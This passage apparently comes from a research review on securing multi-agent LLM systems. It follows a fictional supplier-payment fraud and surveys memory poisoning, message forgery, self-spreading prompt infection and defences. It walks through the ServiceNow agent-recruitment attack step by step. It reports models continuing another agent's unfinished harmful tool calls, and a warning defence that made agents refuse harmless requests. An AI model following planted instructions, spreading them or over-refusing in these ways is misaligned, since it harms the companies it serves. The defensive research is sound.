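Here Δᵢⱼ is the effect of removing both memories. An effect of 1 means that the payment stops, and 0 means that it still goes through. If an attack needs two memories, removing either one or both stops the payment, so Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If two memories each record that finance confirmed the account, removing only one doesn't stop the payment because the other remains, but removing both does, so Ω is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An investigator who tested only single removals would conclude that neither memory caused the payment.

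Testing five recalled memories one at a time takes five reruns, or fifteen if every pair is tested too. With twenty memories, testing each one and every pair takes 210. Each test also needs repeating because an agent's choices vary from run to run. *MemAudit* (2026) combines this kind of tracing with a search for structural anomalies in the memory store after an attack. *DriftGuard* (2026) applies causal tracing while the agent is in service.

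### Why deleting the entry may not be enough

Removing the poisoned memory works well if the agent has not yet used it. When Gao and colleagues took the poisoned entry out of the recalled set and repeated the task, 95.7% of the corrupted responses became correct for attacks with a single false memory and 92.2% for attacks with a trigger. For attacks spread over several memories, removing the whole set corrected 88.9%.

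By the time Harrow complains, though, the false note has left traces elsewhere:

1. The fraudulent letter is still in the mailbox, where the mail agent may read it again and save a new note.
2. The wiki contains the false account number.
3. The harness has stored a summary of the payment, which says that the company paid Harrow at the new account.
4. A later summary of supplier activity may repeat this in other words.

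Deleting the original note leaves all four in place, and the payment agent could recall either summary when Harrow sends its next invoice. Agents that write their own procedures are even harder to clean. Hermes turns completed tasks into reusable skills and revises them after each use. Dash and colleagues explain that Hermes treats any step that ran without an error as validated and builds later steps around that step. Removing a planted step may then break the rest of the procedure.

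If every memory links to its sources, the company can delete everything derived from the letter, but it has to decide what counts as derived. A session that recalled the false note may have written ten memories, nine of them unrelated to Harrow. Deleting all ten is safe but wasteful, and the number to delete grows with each session that recalls any of them.

Restoring a snapshot of the store from before the attack avoids this search. Torres and colleagues reset each agent to a saved state before every attack. A company also has to choose the snapshot's date. If the letter arrived three weeks ago, the company loses three weeks of memories, and if the letter arrived earlier than anyone thinks, the snapshot already contains the false note. The company could recover some of the lost memories by running the later sessions through the memory system again without the letter. Yang and colleagues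 used this kind of replay to fill agents' memories for their experiments. Replay would take at least one model call per session, and the model might not save the same things the second time.

The snapshots should include any defence that learns from experience. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that writes itself a faulty policy after observing a real attack. The policy still blocks the original attack but causes a lasting loss of availability.

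None of this reverses what the agents did outside the memory store. Someone has to correct the wiki, ask the bank to recall the $4,800, and check every payment and email the agents have sent since the letter arrived.

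## What goes wrong when agents take instructions from other agents?

The payment agent at the example company never reads a supplier's email. It acts on a message from the mail agent, such as a request to pay Harrow Paper $4,800. That message can mislead it in three ways:

- *Forged sender*: an impostor wrote the message and put the mail agent's name on it.
- *Manipulated sender*: the mail agent wrote it after following an instruction hidden in an invoice.
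- *Honest error*: the mail agent wrote it and nobody interfered, but it misread the invoice.

The payment agent may receive the same words in each case. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of attacks and defences by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), argues that failure between agents begins when a system trusts their messages by default. In a well-isolated system, a message is one input to the receiving agent's decision and does not control the agent.

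### What a signature proves

If the payment agent accepts any correctly formatted message that names the mail agent as its sender, an attacker with access to the company's network could request a payment without using the mailbox. If agents look one another up in a directory, an attacker could also register an agent under a plausible name and wait for other agents to send it work.

A digital signature prevents the forgery. The mail agent's harness holds a private key and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of the message. The payment agent's harness checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one digit. The signed text should also include an expiry time and a number that is valid only once, or an attacker could record a genuine request and send it again. Encryption, by contrast, hides the message from anyone listening on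 the network.

| Failure | Signature check | What could still stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Forged sender | Fails | The signature check itself |
| Manipulated sender | Passes | Comparing the account with the bank's own records |
| Honest error | Passes | Comparing the request with the original invoice |

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) likewise call authentication insufficient, because a recognised sender may be pursuing an unsafe plan. The signature also doesn't show where the mail agent got the account number, so the record of its origin can be lost between two agents even when each is well protected.

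More elaborate identity schemes have the same limit. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes BlockA2A, which gives agents decentralised identities and anchors a log of their messages in a blockchain. This makes agents from different organisations accountable and lets the system revoke an agent's access. A company could use the log to prove which agent sent a bad request, but the request would still arrive with a valid identity.

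### A harmless request to ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT requests, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and pass work between them. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed that an attacker could use this feature to make a harmless agent recruit a more powerful one. The Hacker News reported the findings in November 2025.

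Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and categorises support tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. He also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

1. The ordinary user opens a ticket. Its description makes the agent's task conditional on copying in the text of another ticket, which this user isn't allowed to read, and suggests getting help from other agents.
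2. The administrator asks the categorising agent to process the new ticket.
3. The agent reads the description and treats the copying as part of its job, although it can't change records itself.
4. The platform's orchestrator looks for an agent that can, and finds the record agent.
5. The record agent copies the confidential text into the ordinary user's ticket.
6. The ordinary user opens the ticket and reads it.

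The copying worked because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, in this case the administrator rather than the user who wrote the hostile text. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give the attacker's account the administrator role and to send the contents of records out by email.

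The categorising agent was a manipulated sender, and the record agent was a confused deputy. No one forged a message, so signatures would not have helped.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible. Both language models that customers could choose supported agent discovery. The platform automatically put agents in the same team if a customer deployed them to the same channel, and it made every published agent discoverable. AppOmni says most users, and even administrators, don't know about the components that do this in the background.

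According to AppOmni, ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk. Customers do control all of these settings, but a customer who accepted the defaults and deployed both agents would have connected them without deciding to.

AppOmni recommends four changes:

- A person should approve each action by a tool that changes records or sends email.
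- A setting that makes all of an agent's tools autonomous if any one of them is should stay off, as it is by default.
- Each team should contain only the agents that one task needs.
- The company should monitor agents for actions that don't fit the original request.

AppOmni sells a monitoring product, AgentGuard, so it benefits if customers worry about this attack, but the other three recommendations don't require its product. AppOmni's evidence is a working demonstration in an environment Costello configured himself, without a success rate or a known victim.

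Approval would probably work well in this case, because an administrator who asked only for a ticket's category has good reason to refuse a change to its description. Putting agents in separate teams helps when unrelated agents share a channel, but it would do less for the supplier payments, where all three agents work on the same task. A stricter rule that gave the record agent only the permissions of the ticket's author would have blocked this attack, but support staff often need records that the author can't see.

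### Instructions that copy themselves

Costello's instruction had to influence only one agent to cause damage. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) designed one that could spread from agent to agent. It directs each agent to perform some action and to repeat the whole instruction in its output, which the next agent reads. The instruction also has space for data collected along the way. For example, a database agent can add customer records there, and a coding agent can later send them to the attacker.

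The researchers tested chains of agents in which the first read an email, a PDF or a web page and the others refined its output. They compared the self-copying text with a plain instruction telling the first agent to pass on a command. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the plain instruction rarely got beyond the second agent. The self-copying text could go further, although its success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw the full history. A company can therefore slow this kind of attack by limiting how much of the conversation each agent sees.

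Copying can also make the attack less effective. In data theft with full histories, the plain command did better by an average of 8.48% once there were more than three agents, probably because copying required each agent to reproduce a long text as well as do its part of the theft. GPT-4o was better than the older GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the attack, but the attack still succeeded more often with GPT-4o because GPT-3.5 often failed to act or made mistakes that accidentally stopped the infection.

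Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one compromised agent, the infection reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in the 10-agent town and 6.3 turns in the 20-agent town. The spread depended on memory, because each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a model assigned. The hostile text normally scored 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. When the text also included an instruction for the scoring model to rate it highly, it scored 10 and spread through the town.

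In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to one million agents that could process images. In each round, half of the agents asked questions, each sending an image from its stored album along with the question. The other half answered and saved the images they received in their own albums. The attacker altered one image to make agents choose it whatever they planned to ask, and to make them produce harmful text. After the attacker put this image in one agent's album, it infected nearly all of the million agents in 27 to 31 rounds.

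### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a population where nobody else is infected yet. In the simplest version of the model by Wu and colleagues, the equivalent for agents is

R = d × q

Here d is the number of agents that a compromised agent passes its content to before it recovers or someone resets it, and q is the chance that each recipient adopts the content and starts passing it on.

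Suppose a large company resets its agents every night, and a compromised agent messages four others before the reset. If each has a 40% chance of becoming compromised, the first agent compromises an average of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 others, so R is 1.6. The next two steps add an average of 2.56 and 4.1 more, which brings the total to about nine compromised agents after three steps. Halving either the number of contacts or the chance of transmission lowers R to 0.8, and the outbreak eventually dies out.

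If each infected agent infects R others on average and R is below 1, an attack reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, including the first. That is five agents if R is 0.8. An attack can also die out when R is above 1. If an infected agent contacts four others and has a 40% chance of infecting each, R is 1.6, but there is still a 13% chance (0.6⁴) that the first agent infects nobody.

Gu and colleagues derived a similar threshold for their simulation. If c is the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that an asking agent infects the one that answers, and γ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round, then

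dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The equation divides by 2 because only half of the agents ask questions in each round. The first term represents new infections, which slow down as fewer uninfected agents remain, and the second represents recoveries. The infection spreads if β is greater than 2γ, and the share of agents carrying the image then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, for example, that share is 75%. If γ rises to 0.5, the infection disappears.

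An agent in the simulation recovers when newer images push the hostile one out of its album, so a shorter album means faster recovery. The number of rounds needed to infect the population grows only with the logarithm of its size. If every contact infects and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. Gu and colleagues proved that any defence ends the outbreak if it keeps the infection rate β at or below twice the recovery rate γ, but they left designing a practical one as an open problem.

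### When an agent continues another's harmful plan

Wu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, apply the epidemic model to cases that begin without an attacker, partly because of reports about the 2026 Hugging Face incident. In their account, an agent occasionally invents a prohibited shortcut while doing legitimate work. If p is the chance of this at each decision and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one such event in M decisions is

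1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

If each of 10,000 independent decisions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad idea, the chance of at least one is about 63%. A large company should therefore expect the occasional bad idea even from well-behaved agents. How far it spreads depends on whether other agents adopt it.

To measure this, the researchers had a version of Alibaba's Qwen model, whose refusals had been weakened, start harmful tasks in 20 scenarios, including refunds, identity management and software releases. The model looked up the relevant facts and prepared a harmful tool call, but the researchers stopped it before the call ran. They then gave this history to another agent as if it were that agent's own earlier work, with a new message that only told it to continue. The table shows how often the second agent carried out the prohibited action, alongside results for a legitimate task and a direct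 request for the same harm.

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model's refusal of direct requests is thus weak evidence that it will refuse to continue harmful work already under way. The researchers found the same pattern, with rates of 0%, 21% and 53%, in a model labelled GPT-5.5, which they reached through a third party and tested with a slightly different format.

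The samples are small, with one run per scenario. Finding no harm in 20 legitimate tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%, which is far too high to call such behaviour rare. Qwen's five-point increase comes from two scenarios that got worse and one that got better, whereas DeepSeek's comes from nine that all got worse. The agents also received the history as their own work, which is more like resuming an interrupted job than receiving a message from a colleague. An agent might treat a message with more suspicion. The experiment covered a single handover, so it gives evidence for q in one setting but doesn't show an outbreak.

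The prepared tool call seems to matter most. When the researchers cut the history short, GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 cases where a complete tool call remained and in none of the 38 where it didn't. DeepSeek caused no harm with any shortened history, but it also never completed the task safely and often ran out of time. A company could therefore let one agent pass on its findings but not a pending action, so that the recipient has to work out the next step from the original request. Wu and colleagues also recommend that the recipient recheck its authorisation before changing anything, but they haven't tested how well either measure works.

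Their study also found that d can be larger than a system's designers think. In public set-ups for testing agents, they found that the coding agent mini-SWE-agent put its supposedly separate containers on a shared network by default. One container could read text from another unless the receiver's network access was switched off. The example company's wiki and memory store are similar indirect routes.

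### Separating attackers from the agents they infect

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *INFA-GUARD* that defences need to treat an attacker's agents differently from the agents they have convinced. In their experiments, the attacker's agents try to persuade the others over several rounds of discussion. If a defence deals only with the attacker's agents, the agents they have convinced continue to spread the false content. With such a defence, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for poisoned memory and 30% higher for hostile tools than with a defence that covered both groups.

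INFA-Guard works in four steps:

1. It converts each agent's messages into embeddings and records how they change between rounds, because an agent that suddenly switches position may be infected.
2. A neural network combines this information with the pattern of who talks to whom. For each agent, it estimates the chance that it is an attacker and the chance that it is infected.
3. The system looks for contradictions. An infected agent must have caught the false content from someone, so if all its neighbours look harmless, either the agent is harmless too or one of the neighbours isn't.
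4. It replaces attackers with copies of a harmless agent and has a language model remove the malicious content from infected agents' replies.

The table gives the share of agents that behaved incorrectly or maliciously after three rounds. In the first three rows, attackers use misleading prompts to spread a wrong answer.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B, no defence | Qwen3-235B, INFA-Guard |
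|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% | 79.3% | 13.4% |
| General knowledge | 41.0% | 15.0% | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| Hostile tools | 67.5% | 2.1% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 6.1% | 44.0% | 8.7% |

The defence also worked in larger groups without further training. Among 50 undefended agents, the share rose from 13.3% after one round to 17.3% after three. With INFA-Guard, it fell from 10.2% to 9.2%. The researchers report that the defence made the agents' models process 7.2% more text and produce 9.3% more, an added expense most companies could afford.

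The same method would be difficult to use for supplier payments. INFA-Guard needs at least one round of messages before it can detect anything, and the payment agent might send the money in that round. Replacing an attacker with a copy of a harmless agent makes sense when all agents discuss the same question, but if the system replaced a compromised mail agent with a copy of the payment agent, no agent would read the mail. The detector also requires training examples with known attackers, which few companies have for their own workflows.

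### From simulated populations to company workflows

The random conversations in *Prompt Infection* and *Agent Smith* are a poor model of most companies. The mail agent sends the same kinds of request to the same two agents instead of meeting a new partner every round. With only three agents, R is not very informative, because the infection almost immediately has no new agents to reach. One successful handover to the payment agent is still enough to lose the money.

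In a chain where each agent contacts only the next one, R can't exceed 1, and an attack's chance of reaching the end is the product of its chances at each step, as with the stages of a memory attack. A shared memory store changes this because one compromised agent can reach all the others at once.

More recent tests give agents realistic roles. *WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that belong to different users, includes a trading system in which a coordinator collects members' opinions on a proposal. The coordinator can finalise a decision only once the votes recorded through a tool meet the group's rules. A persuasive message can't create a recorded vote, but the benchmark also includes poisoned market evidence that could influence how members vote.

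A company also can't pick one structure that is safe for every purpose. *architecture matters for multi agent security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments with six models in which researchers varied the agents' roles, connections and memory. The safest pattern of connections in one environment was the most dangerous in another, and a system's performance didn't predict its security. The experiments adapted tests in which users ask for something harmful, so they don't directly measure how agents respond to hidden instructions. Still, the results suggest that a company should test the arrangement it uses.

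Such tests are especially scarce for slow attacks. Chu sorted the surveyed papers by the part of the system they address and the time an attack takes. Only 9 of the 144 resulting entries combined attacks that develop across sessions or wait for a trigger with a focus on coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem or governance.

### What suspicion costs

Defences that limit the spread of attacks can also make agents less cooperative. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in a simulated laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent a message meant to make the group sabotage its equipment, then let the agents pass it on. The agents usually reworded the message instead of copying it, so a filter that looks for repeated text would miss much of the spread.

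The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One adds a warning to each agent's standing instructions. The other, which they call a vaccine, gives each agent a false memory of safely handling a different malicious request. Each defence also has an active version, in which the agent tries to stop the message from spreading. A separate test measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests. The table shows averages across five OpenAI models.

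| Defence | Sabotage avoided | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Some results were much worse than the averages. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the active warning prevented all sabotage but lowered acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. With GPT-3.5, both warnings led to more sabotage than no defence. GPT-4o-mini avoided sabotage only half of the time, with or without the ordinary vaccine.

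In this study, the warnings made agents less cooperative, but the vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation on average. Security therefore doesn't always reduce cooperation, although the paper's title suggests it does. The active vaccine prevented more sabotage than the active warning, but the difference is within the margin of error, so its real advantage is that agents remained cooperative. However, accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together, and the study used simple attacks on models that are now old. Vaccines might do worse against an attacker who knows about them.

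Lee and Tiwari's results show that a prompt-based defence can fail once an attacker adapts. Marking the text from other agents with a special symbol at first stopped every attack, but after the researchers changed the attack to neutralise the symbol, 76% of attempts succeeded. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it lowered the success rate by only 5% when used alone. The label and the symbol together stopped all the attacks in their test, but the researchers wrote those attacks by hand and expect that a program could generate ones that get through.

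Jing and colleagues think separating privileges, dividing up memory and monitoring the routes between agents is more promising than filtering prompts. ServiceNow customers who split their agents into teams do lose some of the automatic cooperation. But a missing permission affects every request the same way, unlike the warnings, whose effect varied by model.

### Errors that spread without an attacker

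Suppose Harrow sends an invoice for 4,800 Canadian dollars and the mail agent leaves out the word "Canadian". The records agent confirms the supplier, and the payment agent sends 4,800 US dollars. The amount is below the approval limit, and none of the messages is forged. The harness then saves a summary of the payment, which the agents may use to check Harrow's next invoice.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) studies how such errors grow when agents build on one another's intermediate results. An initial false fact or departure from the source or task can lead the group to a false consensus. Agents can also drop uncertainty when they summarize. One agent's "Harrow appears to have changed banks" may become "Harrow has changed banks" in the next agent's summary, and a third agent then has no reason to check.

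Having one agent review another's work can reduce errors, but how much depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues tested two such schemes, one in which agents challenge what others tell them and one in which an inspector reviews the messages. On the common-sense questions, the inspector reduced the share of wrong agents from 59.3% to 26.9% with GPT-4o-mini, but only from 79.3% to 76.3% with Qwen3-235B. The challenges helped less than the inspector did with GPT-4o-mini and slightly more with Qwen3-235B. In these tests someone was deliberately spreading wrong answers, and reviewers might find accidental errors easier to correct.

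A reviewer also needs independent information to check against. If the mail agent misreads 2% of invoices and the reviewer sees only its summaries, a company with 1,000 invoices a month still has about 20 errors a month. If the reviewer reads the original invoices and makes independent mistakes at the same rate, both will be wrong on about 0.4 invoices a month. Two agents that use the same model may well misread the same unclear invoice, so the real number would probably be between 0.4 and 20.

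## Why does an agent take different paths on the same task?

Suppose the clerk asks the mail agent to process the same Harrow Paper invoice on two mornings. On Monday it looks up the supplier and requests the payment. On Tuesday it emails Harrow to ask for a missing order number. Nobody has attacked it, and either choice may be reasonable. The difference can come from several sources:

| Source of variation | Example | What the company can do about it |
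|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The software picks the next word at random from the likely ones | Set the temperature to zero or fix the random seed, if the provider allows it |
| Numerical differences | The server rounds differently when it is busy | Use a deterministic server, which is slower |
| Context or memory | The agent has stored a new note about Harrow | Restore a saved copy for a test |
| Tool results | Someone has edited the wiki, or the bank's interface times out | Supply recorded results for a test |
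| Model update | The provider replaces the model behind the same name | Ask for a fixed version, until the provider retires it |

The last three causes change the model or its context, so even a perfectly repeatable system could respond differently. Sampling and numerical differences can change the output even when both stay the same.

### Sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score, or logit, for every possible token. The sampling software then turns the scores into probabilities:

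pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose "pay" scores 2, "ask" scores 1 and nothing else is likely. The software picks "pay" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero the formula no longer applies, and the software takes the token with the highest score. The agent should then choose "pay" every time, but in practice it may not.

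### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store the scores with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of the additions varies. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. Kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on its chips, split up the additions differently for different batch sizes to keep the whole chip busy. The mail agent's score for "pay" can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server. This matters only when two tokens have almost the same score. According to the paper, the kernels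 involved give identical results whenever the whole batch is identical, which contradicts the common explanation that results vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

To measure the effect, the laboratory sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the laboratory switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

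The fix makes the server slower. In a separate speed test on a much smaller Qwen model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, still 62% longer than normal.

Later estimates of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. SGLang also lets users fix the random seed of each request, which makes sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model and found that batch-invariant kernels increased the time for one generation step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. The paper's own method took 32.6 milliseconds. It keeps the fast kernels but pads every batch to the same size during generation,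 so the order of additions stays the same. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needed determinism, the server had to use the slower kernels for the whole batch, and total output fell by 56%.

The deterministic modes also don't work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes in SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program, with two models. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. One vLLM configuration gave matching scores in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server divided a long prompt differently. The test required every score to match to the last bit, and many mismatches would never change a word of the output. Still, a company that needs repeatable output should test the mode with its own model.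 The paper's own system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the ordinary modes.

A company that uses a model through a provider's API usually can't choose the kernels or control the batches, so its agents' behavior will vary somewhat even at temperature zero.

### How a small difference grows

The first split in the Feynman answers was harmless because Queens is part of New York City. An agent's wording can matter more when it acts, because it may determine what the agent reads next. If the records agent searches the wiki for "Harrow" in one run and "Harrow Paper bank details" in another, it may get different pages. Those pages enter the context, and every later decision depends on them.

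Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how coding agents vary when they repeat the same task. They combined three models with two harnesses and gave each of the six resulting agents 500 software problems. Each agent attempted the full set ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts. An agent's attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of the tokens and then followed different strategies.

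The share of problems an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread, and it lowered one agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, although another model was unaffected. A company that lowers the temperature for security could therefore lose performance and still not get a repeatable agent.

Results on individual problems vary much more than these averages. One agent solved 34.4% of problems per attempt on average. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. It solved the other 37.4% on some attempts and failed on others, so one attempt would not have shown whether it could solve them reliably.

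Long tasks also give an agent more chances to leave the expected path. If it makes 20 decisions and follows the path 99% of the time at each one, the chance of a complete match is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So about 18% of runs depart from the path somewhere. If the agent follows the path only 95% of the time at each decision, the share of runs that match it completely falls to 36%. What an agent does after a departure doesn't affect these figures, because the run no longer counts as a match. A departure isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that checks for duplicate invoices before looking up the supplier, rather than after, may do the job just as well.

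### The same tools with different arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) separates an agent's choice of tools from the arguments it gives them, such as a search term or an email address. Six models each performed 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, for 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so the variation came from the models.

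The first measure compares the order of tools in two runs:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

Suppose one run searches the mailbox, opens the attachment, looks up the supplier and pays, while another does the same but also checks for duplicates. The runs differ by one edit and the longer one has five calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The second measure divides the number of arguments two calls share by the number of distinct arguments across the two calls. If two payment calls have the same account and amount but different reference texts, they share two of four distinct arguments and score 0.5.

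On average, the agents scored 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Vague requests lowered the argument score to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clear ones. Differences between models in this score were not statistically significant. A clerk who asks the agent to "pay invoice 1182 from Harrow" instead of "deal with Harrow" may therefore get more consistent behaviour without changing the model.

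Combinations of model and task with similar tool sequences across runs (0.90 or above) produced correct results 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Some of this gap may arise because easy tasks produce both consistent and correct runs. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. That is reasonable when agents phrase a search differently or write a date in another format, but not when they make payments, because two calls with the same amount and reference but different bank accounts would also score 0.5.

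Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring only those calls. But even the hard tasks needed only about three tool calls on average, which left little room for later differences. Such monitoring would also miss the attack in the doctored Harrow invoice. The mail agent's first two calls search the mailbox and open the attachment, whether or not the attachment is hostile, and the instruction in it can only affect later calls.

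The study used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which developers have since replaced, so its averages may not describe current agents. Real tools would probably add variation because their results change.

### Training an agent to repeat itself

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, propose a measure that covers the rest of a run instead of a single step. Take two independent runs that start from the same point. At each step t, a language model compares their actions and assigns a disagreement d of 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. The divergence is the average, over many pairs of runs, of

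Σ γᵗ × d(aₜ, a′ₜ)

Here aₜ and a′ₜ are the two actions, and γ, set to 0.8, gives later steps less weight. If two runs agree at the first step, contradict each other at the second, are unclear at the third and agree from then on, their total is 0 + 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 1.12. The researchers trained a small neural network to estimate the average from the conversation so far. The network can therefore score a run partway through, without a second run for comparison.

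They then trained small Qwen models with low divergence as a reward. They tested the models on eight tasks from each of two benchmarks, running each task eight times at temperature zero. The standard deviation of the agents' progress, divided by its average, fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a model of 3 billion parameters, this ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on general tool tasks and from 1.32 to 0.91 on airline customer service.

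The exception was a larger model on the airline tasks, where the ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.89. On one task, the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354, but average progress fell much further, from 0.375 to 0.125, so the agent had become more consistent partly by failing more often. Training halved this model's directly measured divergence on the general tasks but did not change it on the airline tasks.

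The measure also counts some harmless differences as contradictions. If one agent books a hotel and then a flight, and another books them in the opposite order, they are counted as disagreeing at both steps, although the customer gets the same trip. The results support the idea of training for consistency, but the tasks were too few and the models too small to show much about how well it would work with the models that companies normally use.

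### A hundred attempts at one percent

Variation also means that an attack that failed once may work the next time. The formula given earlier for an agent's occasional bad ideas also applies to repeated attacks. With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose the 1% is an average across 100 companies, where one company's agent always follows the hidden instruction and the other 99 agents never do. An attacker who picks one of these companies at random and sends it 100 copies of the email has a 1% chance of success, not 63%.

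The coding agents in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues show the same effect on ordinary work. If every attempt had an independent 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 88% of problems at least once in five attempts and about 0.5% every time. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. Some problems were easy for that agent and others nearly impossible, so repeated attempts helped less than the average success rate suggests. The attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it was using a computer, described earlier, follow a similar pattern. If attempts were independent, an attack with the average single-attempt success rate would almost certainly succeed within 30 tries, yet about a fifth of the attacks had not succeeded after 200.

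The risk can also rise because an attacker can learn from a failure and write a better email, or because a partly successful attack may leave a false memory that helps the next one. A company can lower the risk by blocking the sender after the first failure. The true figure for a particular company could therefore be higher or lower than 63%, which is mainly a warning that a low success rate per attempt can add up.

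### Repeatable, predictable and safe

A perfectly repeatable agent can still be insecure, so non-determinism is not the root of the security problem. Suppose the company runs the mail agent on a deterministic server, and the model follows the hidden instruction in the doctored invoice. Given the same context, it will do so every time. An attacker who can run the same model with similar instructions could test emails until one works and then send it once. The same email would usually fail against an agent that follows the instruction in only one run out of three.

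Repeatability helps the defenders reproduce the failure and confirm that a change has fixed it for that email, but it doesn't let them predict what the agent will do with a different one. A hash function, which computes a short code from a file, is also repeatable without being predictable. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a code that nobody could have guessed from the first. Similarly, a deterministic agent could pay one invoice correctly and mishandle another that differs by a few words.

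Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also measure these properties separately. For each task, their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half of the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Other scores measure how well an agent copes with reworded requests or reordered data, and whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.

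The researchers calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtracting the result from 1. A payment agent that sends money to a thief in 1% of its tasks, at the maximum severity of 1, would still score 0.99. They therefore leave safety out of their overall average, because averaging could hide a rare disaster. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly as the models became more capable. They did not test attacks, so a high score would not show that an agent resists planted instructions.

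An agent can also be safe even if it takes different paths on the same task. For example, if the payment tool accepts only accounts that match the bank's own records, it matters much less which wiki page the agent reads first.

### Testing, audits and investigations

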